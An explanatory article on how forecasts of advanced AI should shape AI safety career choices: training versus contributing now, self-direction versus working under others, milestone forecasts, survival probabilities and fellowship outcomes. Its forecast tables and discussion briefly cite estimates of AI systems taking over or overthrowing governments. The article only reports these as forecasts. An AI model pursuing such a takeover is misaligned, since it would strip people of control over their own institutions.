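# Short AI timelines and the choice between building your own capability and working under others' direction in AI safety

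## The two decisions and why timelines bear on them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because its makers cannot control it. Technical researchers in the field test how AI systems behave and look for ways to make them behave as intended. They generally work as scientists or engineers at large AI companies, universities or independent nonprofits, according to *AI safety technical research*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Other work in the field includes government policy, security, advocacy and grantmaking, which are among the nine AI-focused paths listed in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*.

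People who want to work in AI safety have to choose what to do with the next few years, and the choice depends partly on how soon they expect advanced AI. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect, ideally with a probability for each year. Career advice most often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Other writers refer to transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Someone with short timelines thinks AI is likely to reach such a level within a few years.

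Newcomers face two decisions that are easy to confuse. They must decide whether to train first or contribute now, and whether to follow their own direction or somebody else's. Ordinary careers combine the two. A student trains in order to pick her own problems one day, while a new employee starts at once on problems the boss has picked. But a person can also train under a strict supervisor, or start useful work now without asking anyone.

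Timelines affect both decisions. Training takes time now and brings its benefits later, so it is worth less if little time remains afterwards. Choosing one's own direction takes time too, because a newcomer has to understand a disputed field well enough to tell good problems from bad ones. Someone who expects AGI in three years may not want to spend one of them on that, and may prefer to rely on an experienced person's judgment about what to work on. Newcomers often already rely on other people's judgment about timelines, since few people work out their own AI forecasts.

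### Four options

Training builds personal capability, meaning the skills, knowledge, judgement, reputation and contacts that let a person contribute more later. Career advisers call much the same thing career capital. Benjamin Todd's *Career capital*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, divides it into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character and "runway", which is how long someone could live comfortably without an income. Runway matters here because people who study or do research on their own are often unpaid.

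Working under direction means doing tasks someone else has chosen, whether or not one shares their reasons. Together, the two decisions give four options.

| | Own direction | Another's direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Train first** | Self-directed study | Supervised training, such as a doctorate or fellowship |
| **Contribute now** | Independent research | A post on someone else's project |

Daniel Ziegler chose self-directed study. He had just finished college, could program, and wanted to do technical safety research, so he emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how best to get into the field. He then spent six weeks with a housemate studying deep reinforcement learning, a way of training AI through trial and reward, by reading 20 to 30 key papers and practising implementing the core algorithms. 80,000 Hours says this was enough for him to start as a research engineer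 on OpenAI's safety team, but warns that such jobs can be very hard to get. His story also dates from when the field was much younger, as he was publishing research by 2019.

Bilal Chughtai got his job in AI research through supervised training. According to 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, he began a doctorate in cosmology, left after a week, took a job that improved his programming and studied machine learning on the side. A series of fellowships led to a job at Google DeepMind with the researcher Neel Nanda, working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Reaching that job took him less time than a doctorate would have. Several years after leaving cosmology, he applied for doctorates again, this time in machine learning. Fellowships like these are open to outsiders. Most of the free or funded programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety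 Programs Map* (2026) require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning.

Independent research is harder to illustrate, because the people who succeed at it tend to end up in institutions. Jeffrey Ding is a fair example. He noticed that many people wanted to know what was happening with AI in China but few knew, so he began selecting and translating Chinese-language articles for a newsletter, which reached 17,000 subscribers. He is now an assistant professor and has testified to the US Senate. Translation is not quite research, but Ding chose the task himself and readers could use the results immediately.

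A job on someone else's project need not be junior. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a grantmaking organisation, where he had come to lead a research team, to help design the character of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model.

Career guides include stories like Ziegler's and Chughtai's because they turned out well. These stories show that a route exists, but give little evidence of how many people try it and fail.

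Training and contributing also overlap more than the table suggests. People can learn in a directed post. When a master's student asked a forum for advice in *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, one reply said that a job at a safety organisation also builds skills, and that the learning there fits the field's problems better. Another noted that doctoral students can contribute research long before they graduate. In 80,000 Hours' guide, Todd goes further and calls learning by doing "often the fastest way to gain a skill". He thinks he gained more career capital from co-founding a nonprofit than he would have from a job in investing. But his nonprofit succeeded, and someone whose project folded in its first year might judge the choice differently.

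How much someone learns presumably depends on the particular position. An engineer who gets regular criticism from a good researcher may learn more than a doctoral student whose supervisor is never around, but an engineer who spends two years maintaining the same software may learn very little about research.

### Direction and deference

Working under someone's direction means letting them decide what you do. It differs from deference, which means adopting someone else's judgement about what is true or important without having checked the reasons yourself. The alternative to deference is an inside view, a judgement built from your own understanding of the arguments and evidence.

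*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) draws the same distinction, calling the first "deferring to authority" and the second "epistemic deferring". People defer to authority because they have agreed to, as when a cook's helper cuts the carrots the cook's way despite preferring another. They defer epistemically because they think the other person knows better, as most patients do with a doctor.

A person can follow instructions while disagreeing with them. Cotton-Barratt suggests that employees in this position openly tell their boss that they are doing the task as asked but think another approach would be better. The boss may accept this, or may realise that the employee needs to understand the reasons to do the job well, or that the plan needs another look. Cotton-Barratt would like more people to take jobs on agendas they do not fully believe in. He argues that large projects need someone who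 can make final decisions, and that groups squeamish about authority will instead pressure their members to agree, which coordinates them less well and does more damage to their thinking.

The reverse also happens. A researcher with no employer might read a famous scientist's list of important problems, pick the one at the top and work on it alone for a year. Nobody gives this researcher orders, and the scientist may not know the researcher exists, but the researcher has deferred completely to the scientist on the most important question, which is what problem to spend the year on.

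Working with other people does not rule out forming an inside view either. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) collected suggestions from people she met around a conference in Oxford, and summarized much of what she heard with one contact's advice to do things, ideally with others. She argues that newcomers need to revise their views as fast as possible, and that they must first have views to revise. On this account, colleagues are useful partly because they can point out a newcomer's mistakes. A job under someone else's direction provides colleagues, but it may not leave much time to argue with them.

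### How the advice changed

In March 2019 many young people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, were applying for jobs at the movement's organisations straight after university. In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, advised most of them to wait and spend the first few years of their careers, perhaps longer, building career capital, often in jobs outside the movement.

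He gave several reasons. New graduates take up an organisation's money and their supervisors' time, and his guess, which he called "very uninformed", was that they typically need between six months and two years in a first job before they contribute more than they take up. The most important skills transfer well between jobs, so people can learn them in many places. Someone who returned to safety work after a successful spell elsewhere might also be more than ten times as valuable as they would have been as a new graduate, although he was unsure of that too. He also suspected that status was distorting people's choices. The people handing out advice and money worked at the movement's organisations, so a job there looked like the natural next step to anyone who admired them.

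Ngo also saw advantages in going straight into direct work. It teaches exactly the skills that the work needs, and it quickly shows people when they have been learning the wrong ones. He thought that people with an excellent fit who learn very fast should probably take this route.

Much of the argument rests on an assumption, which Ngo flagged, that work in the first few years of a career is generally much less valuable than later work. That is plausible for most careers, but it requires that there be time for the later work. Ngo was thinking about what the movement would be short of in 10 to 20 years, and he set no date after which a well-trained person would arrive too late. The idea of such a date already existed, since the philosopher Toby Ord had analysed in 2014 how the best time for different kinds of work depends on when a risk arrives.

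The master's student in *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* was studying AI in Amsterdam and had planned on a doctorate of four to five years followed by a research job in safety. Recent progress in AI moved the student's estimate to about a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years, and engineering, which seemed to need much less preparation, began to look better. The student thought the choice depended on personal fit and on two comparisons. The first was between working as an engineer in a year and working as a researcher in five or six years. The second was between working as an engineer and working as a researcher in the years just before human-level AI, when the field's needs might differ from today's.

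Some advisers thought that timelines should not change the decision much. The forum post *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* added that many people should not do a doctorate on any timeline, and that starting one before checking whether you can go straight into the work looks like a mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* took a similar line on doctorates in machine learning. It argued that some jobs have vastly more impact than others and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach the best ones, so people who skip it may lose a lot in the long run for a small gain now.

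In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, a change it described as a bet. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had still covered many other causes. It said that AGI might come much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was a window for influencing AGI before laws and norms were in place. It suggested that readers consider whether to shorten their own "impact-payoff horizons", which means favouring work whose benefits arrive sooner.

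The forecast behind that bet has since changed. In January 2026, the announcement's wording went from AGI by 2030 to AGI "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Anyone who dropped a doctorate in 2025 because of the original wording acted on a timeline that 80,000 Hours now considers less likely than a later one.

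The organisation's newer advice reflects this uncertainty. In 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, Todd treats both skipping training and training for too long as mistakes. He writes that the bar for delaying one's impact should be much higher if AI is going to change everything within five years, but that nobody should be certain it will, and that the slower scenarios still matter. In *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, from May 2026, he sketches three timelines, ranging from a couple of years to a few decades, and discusses career plans for each.

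Researchers still disagree about what this means for long training. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, said at Stanford in June 2026 that AGI could arrive within three years and that young researchers should stop treating the path from doctorate to tenure as safe. He also warned that a single prompt to an AI model may soon outdo two years of a researcher's work, according to *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), a report of the talk by the Chinese news site Huxiu. *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, 2026) calls this one of the most exciting times to begin a doctorate. Isola writes that a doctoral student's job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, and that if the frontier moves, the student can move with it. Unlike Sohl-Dickstein, he expects human expertise to matter for a long time, and he thinks it will still take about as many hours to acquire.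 Neither is a neutral judge, since Isola advises doctoral students at MIT and Sohl-Dickstein works for a company that is building the systems he describes.

### The graduate's two offers

Suppose a machine-learning graduate wants to work on AI safety and has two offers. One is an engineering job she could start now, building and running experiments that a lead researcher has chosen. The other is a two-year training program that would prepare her to lead her own research.

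The engineering job is real safety work. Teams that study present-day AI models do a great deal of programming, and they can't learn from an experiment until someone builds it. However, *AI safety technical research* rates research lead roles as probably higher in impact in general, though it adds that personal fit is likely to matter most.

Whichever offer she accepts, she will work under somebody for the next two years, either a lead researcher in the job or a supervisor in the training, so she isn't simply choosing between obedience and independence. Any independence would come afterwards. Her choice also doesn't settle what she will believe. She could take the job while thinking that the project is aimed at the wrong problem, or finish the training having absorbed all of her supervisor's opinions without testing any of them.

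She also has two options that nobody has offered her. She could spend some weeks on a course of study she planned herself, as Ziegler did with his housemate, or start a small project and publish the results, as Ding did, if her savings would cover it. The engineering job might teach her much of what she would need to lead research later, depending on the team. Most of the training place's value lies in work she would do after the two years, and she does not know how much time she would have left to do it.

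## Turning forecasts into a personal deadline

The graduate with two offers wants to know the chance that her work can still make a difference by the time she does it. Her deadline is the date after which it no longer can. Nobody publishes forecasts of that date, but forecasters do publish dates for AI milestones, such as AI doing AI research without people. She has to decide which milestone comes closest to her deadline, then use its forecast to estimate the chance that her work can still make a difference in each future year.

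### Which milestone

People who seem to disagree about dates are often forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, defines it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI. This is close to what others call automated AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is what the group means by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those unrelated to AI.

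In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. To count, the AI must double the rate of progress and be able to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He chose this threshold because many plans need to pay off before it is reached, and plans that pay off later are likely to be seriously disrupted. In a July 2026 interview, he told Robert Wiblin that this threshold is "the deadline for alignment", the work of making AI do what people intend.

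These milestones could be years apart. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to a brilliant new graduate who has never run a company or reported a difficult story. He guesses it could need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. So AI might beat experts on every test well before it changes the economy.

None of these dates is automatically the graduate's deadline. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things that people might be timing, including the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. That comes nearest to a deadline, but it applies to everyone at once, and one person's deadline can fall sooner. If the graduate takes the engineering job, her lead researcher may not need her to build experiments once an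 Automated Coder exists, although somebody will still have to choose them. Research on how to supervise automated researchers has to reach AI companies before they hand their research over to AI, even if ordinary life carries on for years afterwards. Advice to governments on mass unemployment could stay useful for longer.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Many forecasters changed their dates in November 2026, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving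 its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively guessed that help from AI explained about 80% of the current acceleration.

The speed-up estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

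Lifland and colleagues treated the report as a surprise. They calculate that it implies AI alone is speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. That version belonged to Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, who in August had put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar forecast earlier in the year, putting a 60% chance on automated AI research by the end of 2028.

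Others gave new forecasts the same month. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, explained his forecast in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and in a series of talks covered in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Kokotajlo discussed his with Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In the table, a median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived, and an 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that it arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never.

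| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Patel |
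| Paul Christiano | Actual AI takeover | About 10% within a year | Constantin |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Forethought |

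Christiano's two rows show how much a forecast depends on the milestone. For the same twelve months, he gives a one-in-three chance of AI that could take over and a 10% chance of AI that does. A newcomer who hears these numbers from two different friends might think that experts disagree, even though both estimates are Christiano's.

Several of the early forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project decided in August that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it. Christiano's one-in-three figure likewise assumes that nobody slows down. Ord's figure is the oldest. He gave it to Wiblin four months before METR published its report.

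### The case for an early date

Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends to estimate when AI would reach the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher. The trend in AI's skill at choosing promising research reaches that level in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does lead to late 2027, and workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up lead to mid-2028. None of these three calculations accounts for AI further speeding up its own improvement. The group's full model does, and its median was February 2027 when they adjusted it to match METR's estimate. The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data and could all be wrong together.

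Anthropic's own statements support this. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI was contributing much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

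The other reason to expect an early date is that recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

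Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he expected it to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, did worse than AI experts. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have been fairly accurate to assume that what they promised within six months would take six to 18.

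Even some people who stressed AI's weaknesses have shortened their timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he defends his new expectation of superintelligence by 2030.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but then grew less comfortable with them. METR found that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but he points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. In one model, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as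 fast with no extra help from AI.

He also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI was making their work up to 12 times faster. He calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli takes that to imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

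His most important objection for someone setting a deadline is that METR studied only AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that transformative AI will quickly follow, because AI may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction, even though he finds the report more persuasive. He became much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Research might still stall for lack of computing power to run experiments. So the November evidence is directly relevant to a deadline based on automated AI research, but only indirectly relevant to one based on transformative AI.

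### Ord's case for a broad range

Ord thinks that most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and instead spread their probability over a wide range of years. His main reason is that well-informed people from different fields still give very different dates. To settle on a narrow range, you would have to think it very unlikely that anyone who disagrees with you understands the matter better than you do.

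Ord also points out that the forecasters themselves are unsure. When Epoch AI, a research group, collected leading forecasts of transformative AI in 2023, each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. He argues that much of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar forecasts. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, another that it will more likely take 10 or 20, and both claims fit Ord's own forecast.

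In the interview with Wiblin, he gave a more direct reason. Progress could be explosive if AI can reach the most advanced levels by making small tweaks to today's methods and keeping the ones that work, but getting there could take much longer if it requires rare new ideas. He thinks there is no evidence yet that AI can produce ideas of that kind. He can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he thinks it's unlikely.

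The gap between experts has narrowed since November. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work used to be 2045. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo now agree that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that either would justify serious preparation. Ord's argument also works best if the people who disagree are about equally reliable, and Todd's scores suggest that they haven't been. Those scores cover only 18 months, though, and mostly concern benchmarks and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. That record is a good reason to give the next few years more weight than Ord does, but not to dismiss the 2030s and 2040s.

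Measuring progress may not settle the question soon either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Why the median is a poor planning date

A plan that pays off only just before a forecast's median year has about a 50% chance of being too late. The median is convenient because it is a single year, but it hides how wide the forecast is. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was 2030. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord notes that most people who hear "four years" imagine something like three to five, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

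Ord also divides that forecast by American presidential term. The forecast gave a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Someone who planned only for the next term because it was the most likely would have ignored almost two-thirds of the probability.

The same confusion followed *AI 2027*, the widely read scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

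Median forecasts also change. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. The forecast behind a decision to start a two-year training programme could change several times before the programme ends.

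### The chance that time remains

A more useful question is how likely the deadline is to still be ahead when the work would matter. If F(t) is the chance that the deadline comes within t years, the chance that it is still ahead after t years is S(t) = 1 − F(t), called the survival function. The table below gives S(t) for an early and a late forecast, counting from December 2026. Each column treats a published milestone as the deadline.

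| Years from now | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% |
| 2 | 40% | 93% |
| 5 | 25% | 80% |
| 10 | 15% | 60% |

The early column's milestone is AI at the level of top experts. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and the midpoint leaves a 50% chance that it hasn't arrived after one year. The later rows follow the shape of Kokotajlo's older forecast, which left 72% at the start of 2029 and 24% at the start of 2037. Interpolating between its published points gives roughly 85% at the end of 2027 and a little over 40% at the end of 2031. The column is these four numbers scaled down in proportion so that the 85% becomes 50%.

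The late column uses Ord's forecast of transformative AI. This is a different milestone from the one in the early column, which accounts for part of the gap between them. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance within three years, about 20% within five and 50% by 2038, and the remaining values come from straight lines between those points. The numbers are rough and only as reliable as the forecasts behind them. Anyone who trusts other forecasters can build a different table in the same way.

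If the graduate trains for two years, she finishes at about the second row. The chance that her deadline is still ahead is then 40% under the early forecast and 93% under the late one. If it is still ahead when she finishes, her chance of having at least three more years under the early forecast rises from 25% to 25% divided by 40%, or a little over 60%, because she now knows that the deadline did not come in the first two years.

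If she finds both forecasts equally believable, she can average the two columns in each row. This gives about a 74% chance that the deadline has not passed after one year, 67% after two, 53% after five and 38% after ten. She should not average the dates when the forecasts reach 50%, which are around the end of 2027 for the early one and 2038 for the late one. A plan aimed only at the midpoint, about 2033, would ignore a chance of roughly one in four that the deadline passes within a year.

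Changing the milestone can change these numbers a lot. Under Christiano's forecasts, there is about a 67% chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government is more than a year away, and a 90% chance that an actual takeover is. The second figure falls quickly over longer periods, since he puts the chance of a takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). A takeover is probably too late a milestone for most safety work, which would have to succeed before anyone built a system capable of one.

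The graduate's deadline may fall before or after the milestone, in which case she should read a different row. Suppose AI companies take a year to adopt a new safety method. A method she finishes in two years will then be adopted in time only if the milestone is at least three years away. The chance of that is about 35% on the early forecast and 90% on the late one. If her work instead stays useful for two years after the milestone, because AI spreads slowly, the same three-year figures apply to work she does in year five.

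The early column still assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown big enough to push the milestone past the end of her training. Her chance of finishing in time is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100%, or 52%.

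## Estimating how long it takes to become useful

The graduate now has a rough estimate of the chance that time will remain after one, two or five years. To use it, she needs to know how long each kind of training takes and how much more she could do afterwards. The length of training is fairly easy to look up, although advertised lengths leave out the months people spend applying. How much more she could do is much harder to find out, because hardly anyone has measured it.

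### Moving across in about three months

People who already have a skill the field needs can become useful fastest. In his May 2026 interview, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said that people can get into operations, communications and policy roles in "just a couple of months", even with no background in AI. He suggests starting with a short reading list and an introductory course, then asking people at the organisations you like what you should do in the next three months to become the best candidate. The next steps are to send many applications and produce one piece of work to show employers. 80,000 Hours recommends a three-month transition guide by Matt Beard for more detail.

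The three-month estimate is for people who are changing fields and already have a relevant skill. An experienced accountant, for example, can already run an organisation's finances and may only need to learn enough about AI safety to understand the organisation's purpose. The basic reading takes a few dozen hours. Someone without a relevant skill may first need to spend a year in an ordinary job.

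Even experienced people often take longer. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Most had already spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. An organisation reported 670 applications for a single post.

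Neither account comes from a fair sample. Career advisers have good reason to encourage people. Most of these interviewees came forward after an earlier article about the field's talent pipelines, and people whose move had gone smoothly were probably less likely to respond. Three months looks like a good outcome, so it isn't a safe figure to plan around.

### Short courses

ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the machine-learning skills used in technical safety research. For its May 2026 course, it made offers to 30 or 35 of 571 applicants (ARENA gives both numbers), or about 5–6%. Twenty-six people finished. ARENA asked them to rate their skills out of ten before and after the course, and to estimate how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

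| One week of teaching on | Before | After | Weeks to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Testing language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Participants estimated that they learned in four weeks what would otherwise have taken almost ten. They spent the fifth week on small projects. One participant thought the speed mattered less than having "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". That seems right for the many people who would otherwise study alone and give up within a few weeks.

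The job outcomes are less informative. Six participants finished with full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because of the course. Eight of the 26 participants already had experience in AI safety when they arrived.

### Mentored fellowships

Fellowships pair each participant with an experienced researcher for a project lasting a few months. At MATS, one of the largest, the autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks and MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month, with another $8,000 a month for computing. The previous programme, that summer, had 2,203 applicants and made offers to 126 of them, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Offers went to about 6% of those interested in empirical research, 4% of those interested in policy and strategy, and 2% of those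 interested in computing infrastructure, though many people chose more than one track. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, estimates its own rate at 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*

Fellows do real research while they train. MATS says that the more than 500 researchers it has supported since late 2021 have co-authored over 160 papers. At LASR Labs, another research programme, half of the papers from the spring 2025 group got into NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A fellowship therefore delays a fellow's contribution by less than its length suggests, although publications can take a while to appear. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, at least 64% of respondents from each of the older groups had published something since the programme. The figures for the two newest groups were 40% and 33%, most likely because they had had less time.

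Waiting is the larger source of hidden delay. ARENA's five-week course took almost 16 weeks from the application deadline on 8 March to the end of teaching on 26 June. MATS's autumn fellowship took six months by the same measure. Applicants can do other things while they wait, but those who are rejected may have to wait for another round. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* MATS has since moved to three programmes a year, which shortens the wait between rounds. One fellowship is also not always enough. Bilal Chughtai, for example, did several.

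### Jobs and degrees

80,000 Hours says strong software engineers could apply to contribute to empirical research right now, even without a machine-learning background. New employees still need help at first, although the job has no formal training period. Richard Ngo guessed that it takes a new graduate six months to two years before their contribution outweighs the help they need.

Some skills are hard to learn except on the job. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted people who could find their way around a large codebase and coordinate with the other engineers working on it. The interviews also covered building safety methods into an AI company's products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding. Nobody can study this work from outside, and it takes senior engineering skills that people usually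 develop over years in industry. AI companies mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ.

A master's degree usually takes one or two years. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says that bachelor's and master's degrees are more time-efficient than doctorates, and that starting a doctorate without finishing it is sometimes worthwhile.

People who earned American doctorates in computing in 2024 took a median of between five and six years from the start of the doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. Across science and engineering, the median was 5.6 years, or 6.8 counting from the start of graduate school, according to its *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. The graduate would have less than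 a 25% chance of finishing before her deadline under the early forecast in the previous section, and a little under 80% under the late one.

In return, the doctorate offers a good route to leading research. 80,000 Hours thinks that anyone who could get into one of the top ten machine-learning doctorates would be on track to become a research lead. Students also publish along the way, so someone who leaves after two years keeps the skills and the papers.

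### Do the programmes make the difference?

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and LASR Labs reports 90% for its own. These figures don't show how likely a fellowship is to get a newcomer a job, because the programmes choose the applicants who look most likely to succeed, and many of those people would have found a job in the field anyway. In an earlier survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend.

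The obvious test of a training programme is to compare people who got in with people who almost did. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) found that none of the 17 programmes it examined had published such a comparison. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, but it doesn't define "impactful".

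The study would be cheap to run, because programmes already score their applicants and know who narrowly missed a place. People just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally able, so any large difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It needs many people near the cut-off, and most programmes are so small that they would have to pool their data.

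Some evidence suggests that the cut-offs are noisy enough for this to work. MATS (2026) found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the year. Scores on a timed coding test helped predict who got in but had no relationship with those ratings. These figures cover only people who were admitted, so applications may predict ability better across the whole pool. Still, someone who narrowly misses a place has learned very little about their own ability.

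Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, whether or not they would have entered it eventually. In a survey from two years earlier, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Kidd also opposed a suggestion to admit one group by lottery, arguing that the results would take 6 to 18 months, that he expects AGI within a few years, and that a weaker group would waste mentors' time. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her proposal uses past applicants and wouldn't change any admissions, which seems to answer his objections.

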